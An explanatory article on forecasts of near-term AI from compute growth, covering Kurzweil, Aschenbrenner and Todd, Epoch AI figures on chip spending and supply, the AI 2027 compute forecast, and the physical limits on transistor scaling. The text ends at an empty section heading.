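# The exponential-growth argument for near-term AI: hardware limits, materials limits and the record of extrapolating technology trends

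## What is the exponential-growth argument for near-term AI?

The exponential-growth argument is a way of forecasting when artificial intelligence will match people at most knowledge work. Many forecasters who use it call roughly that level of ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the term has no agreed definition. For about fifteen years, developers have trained leading AI models with several times more computation each year, and the models have become more capable as the computation grew. The forecasters extend this measured trend a few more years and conclude that AI with very large consequences could arrive in that time.

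Critics answer that exponential growth never lasts. They say that chips are near physical limits, that money, electricity or memory will run short, and that earlier technologies that grew this way levelled off. Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that the growth will end, but they disagree about when, and about how capable AI will be by then.

### Exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If it starts at x₀ and has doubling time T, then after a time t it stands at

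x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every six months doubles eight times in four years, growing from 1 to 256. This growth appears as a straight line on a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

Growth that runs into a limit tends to follow an S-curve instead, which mathematicians also call a sigmoid. The usual formula is the logistic one:

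x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest at that point and slows afterward. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
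| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

Ordinary measurement error would hide the differences between the three curves for the first five years, so the early part of a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. In the table, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point only from about year 10 to about year 20.

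### The terms of the debate

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly one and a half orders of magnitude per decade.

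A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, model size and data grow. Each tenfold increase in compute has brought a roughly similar gain, so steady improvement needs exponentially growing compute. A time horizon measures ability directly, as the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

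### The four premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. The compute that goes into AI has grown exponentially.
2. It will keep growing at something like that pace for some years.
3. Capability rises with compute.
4. The level of capability that matters lies within reach of the growth still to come.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though people disagree about where the growth came from. If it came mostly from larger budgets and little from better chips, it can stop when budgets stop growing. Physical limits on transistors, shortages of memory or electricity, and the record of technologies that stalled count against the second premise.

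Critics doubt the third premise for different reasons. Developers may run out of good text to train on, and lower prediction error may not lead to more useful work. A critic who accepts the first three premises can still doubt the fourth, because nobody knows how much compute the level in question requires, or whether compute is what it requires. Whether today's methods have a fundamental weakness is a separate question from whether chips will run short, though much of the public debate treats the two as one.

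### Kurzweil and computation per dollar

The older version of the argument comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

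He argued that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, and he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. But he thought engineers would move to another technology when one slowed, so that the successive S-curves would add up to continuing exponential growth. He proposed three-dimensional circuits as the sixth technology in the series.

Kurzweil also offered a mechanism. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones:

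V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

The prediction of exponential growth depends heavily on the first assumption. If each discovery added less than the one before, so that computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback loop would make computing power grow linearly. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because, he argues, independent innovations multiply one another's effects. His evidence is the historical record, but *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, an assessment of his 2005 book, criticizes him for apparently picking technologies that fit his law and passing over many that broke it.

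He did anticipate the objection that resources run out. He grants that rabbits reaching a new continent multiply only until they run out of food and space, but he holds that technology draws on inputs with no such near limit: the tools that each stage provides for the next, and human ingenuity under changing market conditions. In his models, the ultimate limits of matter and energy lie beyond this century. His reply concerns the long run and leaves open whether a new technology arrives on time. A ten-year gap between two S-curves would hardly show on a plot of a century, but it would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2030.

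In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in about 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every 16 months. Growth was fast and still exponential, but it did not accelerate as he had forecast. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data in 2001 gives a much larger factor, about 220,000, between 2005 and 2023.

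*Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, puts the 2023 level two orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's projection. The comparison is inexact because the 2001 forecast counted a kind of neural-network calculation that he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional kind.

Kurzweil needs a figure for the fourth premise to get from hardware to a date for human-level AI, and he estimates it from the brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He notes that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years, because exponential growth covers the difference quickly. The arithmetic is correct if the growth continues.

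He also said explicitly that brain-sized hardware is necessary but not sufficient. Human-level AI also needs the "software of intelligence", and in 2001 he thought the most promising way to get it was to scan human brains and copy their design. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the 2024 book, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. By 2045 he expects what he calls the Singularity, in which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence a millionfold.

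Kurzweil's later date, 2045, also depends on a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt human society, which can't be derived from the hardware trend, however good that trend is. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs his argument and finds that he reached 2045 largely by extrapolating hardware and combining the result with this estimate.

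### Counting orders of magnitude

The newer version covers a few years of AI development in detail rather than taking a century-long view. Its best-known statement is "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He asked what had produced the step from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), two of OpenAI's language models.

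He found three sources. Training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, mainly because companies spent more. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, added about as much again. Multiplying the two gives growth in "effective compute". He called the third source "unhobbling", meaning techniques that get more useful work out of an already trained model, such as having it reason step by step or giving it software tools. He cited a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on which GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the bare model to nearly 40% with better follow-up training, tools and supporting software.

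His count, in orders of magnitude, runs as follows.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The first jump took models from roughly the level of a preschool child to that of an able high-school student. Aschenbrenner argued that a second jump of similar size should take them to expert level, and he therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

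The left-hand column is fairly solid because it rests on public estimates, although AI companies have largely stopped publishing their efficiency gains. The right-hand column is a projection. Converting orders of magnitude into school years is the weakest step, because no unit of measurement connects them and equal increases in compute may not bring equal increases in usefulness. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison with human intelligence while conceding that it is "difficult and flawed".

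He argues that a shortage of training text could make the third premise false. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, has about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point, so more compute might stop producing better models. He guesses that laboratories will find a way round this but sees "a very real chance" that progress will stall.

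Aschenbrenner once distrusted forecasts that AGI would arrive soon because they seemed to single out the present decade for no good reason. He changed his mind when he began to express his uncertainty in orders of magnitude of compute instead of years. If the compute that AGI needs is equally likely to fall in each of the next ten orders of magnitude, developers who add one order of magnitude a year will cover half of that range in five years. At the pace of Moore's law, the same half would take more than thirty. On this reasoning, even someone who has no idea how much compute AGI needs should give extra weight to the years in which compute grows fastest.

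The two versions have different weak points. Kurzweil's argument relies on growth in computation per dollar, so the end of transistor shrinking seriously undermines his case unless a successor technology is ready. The growth Aschenbrenner describes came mostly from spending and from chips specialised for AI, and by his estimate it ran at close to five times the speed of Moore's law. Slower progress in transistors would weaken his case somewhat, but a loss of investors would weaken it far more.

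### Todd's concession, and why timing decides

Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) updated this version of the argument for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Todd estimated that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving threefold, which multiply to about twelvefold annual growth in effective compute. If that trend continued, someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by around 2028, for about $10 billion.

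Todd added a source of progress that had barely begun when Aschenbrenner wrote. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach models long chains of reasoning. This let them give models more time to think about hard problems and build agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Todd gave most weight to the growth in time horizons, the length of the tasks these systems can complete, and extrapolated it to projects of several weeks by 2028.

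Then comes the concession. Todd does not think the drivers can keep their pace much beyond 2030, and he goes through them:

- Money: a training run ten times larger than the $10 billion one would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the step after that trillions.
- Power: he expected AI chips to use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would mean 40% or more.
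- Chips: TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many as it did in early 2025, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- People: each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady algorithmic progress needs a research workforce that keeps multiplying, and the supply of talent is finite.

He expected growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. In his illustration, if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of two and a half. Aschenbrenner had reached much the same view, describing the spending increase and the specialisation of chips as one-time gains and predicting "a slow slog" after the early 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then.

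The newer case therefore depends on whether AI can earn enough to pay for its next round of training, and do enough AI research to make up for the shortage of human researchers, before progress slows. Todd put the chances at about even, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

In the opposing case he took most seriously, AI keeps succeeding at well-defined problems but stays poor at vague, long projects that depend on a lot of context, because such work gives no quick signal of success to train on. Revenue would then be too low to justify training runs above $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028. A companion piece published two months later (80,000 Hours, 2025) accepted that there was "a good chance" AGI would not arrive by 2030.

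Growth in training compute must eventually end, because spending cannot keep rising at its recent rate. Todd attributes much of the growth to spending that grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $10 billion training run in 2028 would be followed by one in 2039 that cost more than the whole world's annual output. Aschenbrenner and Todd accept that growth must end and build their forecasts around it. Kurzweil accepts it too, for each single technology and eventually for computation as a whole.

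The other claim is that growth will end before AI reaches some stated level, and only this claim contradicts the forecast. To support it, a critic needs to estimate how many orders of magnitude of effective compute remain before the slowdown and how many the stated level requires. Physics, supply figures and company accounts provide evidence about the first number. The second is much harder to estimate, and both forecasters and their critics are mostly guessing at it.

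## How much of the growth in AI compute came from better chips, and how much from more money?

Higher spending accounts for about two thirds of the recent growth in AI computing power, and chips that do more computation per dollar account for the rest. The split varies from year to year, and in 2025 better chips contributed somewhat more than money. Nearly all the figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates AI trends from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. When two of its figures agree, they often rely on the same data.

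### How fast compute has grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large systems, reports that training compute for the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is little data on the leading companies' runs after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

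The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. The resulting H100-equivalents (H100e) measure theoretical performance and include some chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. Most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

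By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes one or two quarters, the chips running by then were equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also saw signs of further slowing, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, that total computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the 2023 surge.

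Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, according to the newest figures, from Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The figures include a large jump in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped TPU chips for Google with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed several years of its computing capacity, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into numbers of chips.

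| End of year | OpenAI's data-centre power | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

Computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while electrical power grew 9.5-fold. Computation per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold, or roughly a third per year, and the rest of the growth came from running more hardware.

### Money, better chips and longer training runs

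The computing power a buyer gets equals dollars spent times computation per dollar, so growth in the two factors multiplies. Each factor's share of the total growth is calculated using logarithms. If both double, computing power grows fourfold, and each accounts for half of that growth.

Epoch AI priced the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Its quarterly figures for chip spending add up to these annual totals, in 2025 dollars.

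| Year | Spending on chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Over 2024 and 2025, spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose 2.35-fold, so spending accounts for about 65% of the growth. Its share fell from about 85% in 2024 to about 43% in 2025 because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which offers roughly twice the H100's performance per dollar. Performance per dollar improves in spurts, when a new generation takes over, so a single year is a poor guide to the split.

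A separate data series produces almost the same result. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months, so higher spending accounts for 69% of the growth rate (9/13).

Training compute has also grown from a third source, longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips, or 48% if it counts only the five largest models of the time instead of the ten largest. Another Epoch AI analysis attributes about a third to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but this adds little, and the data cover only 22 models.

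A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much, so longer runs partly reflect higher spending. Faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much. Growth in FLOP/s per chip therefore overstates the contribution of better chip design, because some of that growth came from larger budgets.

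Training runs can't keep getting longer for much more time. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027. Run length has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Without that growth, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

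#### The sum that comes out too low

Epoch AI also offers a simple way to project growth in the world's computing power. The capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, has been rising about 70% a year. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

so computing power added each year should be about 2.2 times the year before. In 2025 it was about 2.7 times as much, and the total stock tripled.

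The low figure for chips explains much of the gap. Chips bought in 2025 had 91% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Combined with the same 1.7-fold growth in capex, that implies compute grew by a factor of a little over 3. Since 2023 the average gain in performance per dollar has been about 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, and 1.7 × 1.45 is about 2.5, which matches the growth rate measured since 2024. These calculations are approximate because capex also pays for buildings and power equipment, and companies often pay for chips and install them in different quarters.

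Another reason the stock grew faster than the additions is that the surge of 2023 and 2024 started from almost nothing, so the chips sold in 2025 were twice the stock at the start of that year. As the stock grows relative to annual additions, its growth rate falls towards theirs, even without supply problems.

Moore's law would multiply computing power by about 1.4 each year, which is a little over a fifth of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Growing budgets account for more than half, so training compute would slow more if budgets stopped growing than if Moore's law ended.

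### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of that supply, and this has been happening for years. According to an older Epoch AI series, total computing power from Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, while the computing power used in leading training runs took about half as long to double.

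The leading developers still have room to expand. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025: OpenAI 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, between 38% and 51% of the chips then running. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out.

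Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly the room could disappear. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

0.20 × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It can't exceed 100%, which it would do after 5.6 years, so by then either the developers' growth would have to slow to the world rate or the world rate would have to rise to match theirs.

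The example used the growth rate for 2025. At the 2.6-fold growth reported in November 2026, the share doubles in 1.6 years and reaches 100% in 3.7 years, around the autumn of 2029. Both versions treat the two growth rates as independent, but developers' orders encourage chip companies to build more, which would postpone the date at higher cost.

AI companies already appear to be competing for chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its rival xAI as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

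Developers can also put a larger share of their compute into a single training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research spending went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Moving compute into the largest training runs could sustain their growth for another year or two, but it would leave less for customers and for the experiments that produce better methods.

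Once the leading developers can no longer raise their share of the world's AI compute, they can keep expanding only if the total grows. If chips keep improving by 30% a year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires capex to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, roughly 9% of present world output. If chips improved by 45% a year instead, the 2029 figure would still be about $7.6 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

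Financing could become difficult before then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page in June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep expanding.

### Why larger projects may take longer

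In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow well before the money ran out, because larger projects take longer to complete. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each step also requires more construction than the last.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
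|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In a fit across the whole range, each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulating delays move the date to around 2035.

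The estimate of a year per step is rough, and Epoch AI says the true delay could be several months shorter. Companies can start on permits before they have the funding, or pay more to build faster. xAI finished its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years.

OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed, contrary to what the argument would suggest. It reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and committed to about $50 billion for 2026. This threefold increase exceeds the 2.2-fold annual growth Epoch AI started from. One likely reason is that OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, and cloud companies began building before they knew how its latest models would sell. The argument should apply more strongly to chip factories, because they take years to build and there is no large stock of idle ones to rent.

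### If spending stops growing

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Slowdown After 2028*, works out what would happen to the largest training systems if budgets levelled off. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The system planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, a 3.55-fold increase each year.

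The cost of a leading system was rising about 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the first sum as borderline plausible and the second as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is about 1.4-fold a year by one estimate. The largest systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at that rate another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

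Readers questioned the size of the slowdown. One expected Nvidia's high profit margins to shrink, so that the same budget would buy more compute. The author replied that removing those margins would save at most about 60% of a system's cost, which would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. Another reader estimated that chip output would still grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. At that rate a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, which is still a drastic slowdown.

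The world's total stock of chips would change more gradually, because old chips keep working while new ones arrive. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, 13.3 million of which were sold that year, and ignores retirements.

| End of year | Additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Spending flat, chips 30% better each year | Spending flat, chips no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
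| 2026 | 53 million | 37 million | 33 million |
| 2027 | 137 million | 60 million | 47 million |
| 2028 | 345 million | 89 million | 60 million |
| 2029 | 866 million | 127 million | 73 million |
| 2030 | 2,168 million | 177 million | 87 million |

If spending stayed at its 2025 level while chips kept improving steadily, the stock of AI compute would still grow almost ninefold in five years, but by 2030 it would be about a twelfth of what the recent trend implies. Its annual growth would fall from 1.9-fold in the first year to 1.4-fold in the fifth, and would eventually settle at 1.3-fold. Spending has already risen well above its 2025 level, so a real freeze would start later and from a larger base, but growth would slow in a similar way.

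### Can revenue pay for more?

The best reply to these calculations is that AI companies have started to earn a great deal of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its latest rate of sales projected over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly nearing $45 billion by May. Epoch AI describes the first-quarter pace, equivalent to 80-fold growth a year, as almost certainly unsustainable.

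Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July, citing one source. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Annualised figures are also calculated as if recent sales will continue for a year, so they can be much higher than what a company actually earns in that year.

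Capex figures are firmer because listed companies publish them. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that after their first-quarter results the four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI. The figure of nearly $1 trillion is a worldwide estimate extrapolated from spending during the year.

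If the two revenue reports are accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $725 billion the four large companies plan to spend. This comparison makes AI's finances look worse than they are, because other businesses also earn money from these chips and the equipment lasts several years. Spread over five years, the spending comes to $145 billion a year, close to the two developers' combined revenue, although the developers also have salaries and other costs to pay.

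Revenue on this scale weakens one of the doubts Todd raised in 2025, that AI might earn too little to justify training runs above $10 billion. A $10 billion run would now cost about a seventh of either company's reported annual revenue. Capex that tripled every year from $1 trillion would be much harder to justify, because revenue would soon have to grow by trillions of dollars a year to keep up. The revenue figures therefore make a spending slowdown in 2026 or 2027 less likely, but they are weak evidence about 2029.

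### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research, leading to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), and some of them can now be checked.

| Quantity | Forecast of April 2025 | Later estimates and reports |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
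| Annual growth of the stock | 2.25-fold | about 3-fold in 2025 |
| Leading developer's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | OpenAI: 0.4 million at the start of the year, 1.7 million at the end |
| Leading developer's compute costs in 2026 | $30–40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion committed |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | nearing an annual rate of $1 trillion |
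| Leading developer's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | Anthropic: reportedly above $65 billion by July |
| Training run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | largest known run: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Dean based the forecast of chip supply on the output of chip factories, packaging and memory. He expected the area of chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold. His forecast for the end of 2025 was close, but growth since then has been faster than he expected. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will end the year near 52 million H100e, compared with his forecast of 40 million. His forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027 required growth of only 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2025.

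His forecasts of spending and revenue were too low. Spending in 2026 is approaching the $1 trillion he forecast for 2027, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. If the report about Anthropic is right, revenue probably passed his forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early.

The public record falls well short of the forecast only on training runs. The largest known run used an eighth of the compute that Dean expected for a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026. Developers may have completed larger runs without publishing the details, or may have used more of their compute for experiments and serving customers. Dean described his forecasts of chip production and distribution as informed, but called the section on how developers divide their compute a "best guess".

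## How close are transistors to their physical limits?

Chipmakers have nearly run out of gains from making transistors smaller, but computing is still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. By one published estimate, chips of today's kind could do about 200 times as much calculation per joule as Nvidia's H100. At the recent rate of improvement, they would reach that level in the early 2040s. The industry plans much smaller gains in transistor density.

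### How shrinking made transistors better

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which pair transistors that switch on at a high voltage with transistors that switch on at a low one. Each time a circuit charges and discharges a gate and its wires, it turns into heat an energy of about

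E = C × V²

Here V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the gate and wires hold per volt.

imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chipmakers, states Moore's law as a shrink of transistor dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size every two years. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. If a finished wafer of silicon costs about the same as before, each transistor costs half as much.

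In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what else happens if a transistor's voltage falls in proportion to its dimensions. The table compares that case with shrinking the transistor at constant voltage.

| Effect of one shrink to 0.7 times the size | Voltage falls to 0.7 times | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× |
| Energy per switch | 0.34× | 0.7× |
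| Heat per area, same clock speed | 0.7× | 1.4× |
| Heat per area, clock 1.4 times faster | 1× | 2× |

While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation brought twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times faster, without producing more heat per square millimetre. Around 2005 voltages stopped falling, so the same increases in transistor count and speed would have doubled the heat. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel.

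Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite measurements in which computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

### Leakage and the voltage floor

Supply voltage stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier in a closed channel. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts that the gate voltage drops below the transistor's switching threshold reduces this leakage at most tenfold. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the circuit requires a lower threshold, and each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold can increase the leakage tenfold.

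In theory a circuit could run on 0.036 volts. A transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex logic that way. In studies of real circuits, the most efficient voltage was near 0.2 volts. Another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage low and 0.3 more to deliver enough current. Operating voltages have stayed at about 0.7 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*.

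Leakage proved more manageable than engineers feared. It grew from about 0.01% of switching power when chip features measured a micrometre to about 10% at 100 nanometres (nm), and industry forecasters in the early 2000s expected it to overtake switching power within the decade. Chipmakers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older transistors, as many as an H100 has, would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt. The FinFET solved the leakage problem, but it did not restart the fall in voltage.

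### Tunnelling and very thin channels

Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier they lack the energy to climb, and the probability rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast by Epoch AI, cites a published estimate of 1.3 nm for the thinnest practical layer of silicon dioxide between gate and channel, including 0.6 nm to allow for rough surfaces. Chipmakers got around that limit by using other insulators, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control.

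The problem with short channels is harder to fix. The drain's voltage competes with the gate's, and the gate loses control of the current. One estimate on Epoch AI's list puts the minimum gate length in silicon at about 3 nm, but engineers working on the IEEE's industry roadmap expected practical channels to stop shrinking at around 12 nm, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*.

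A thinner channel gives the gate more control because every part of the channel is close to it. But in very thin silicon, electrons move less freely and the current through a switched-on transistor drops sharply, as imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains. This limit is specific to silicon. Some other semiconductors form crystals of flat layers about 0.7 nm thick, and electrons should still move fairly easily through a single layer.

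### Wires and memory cells

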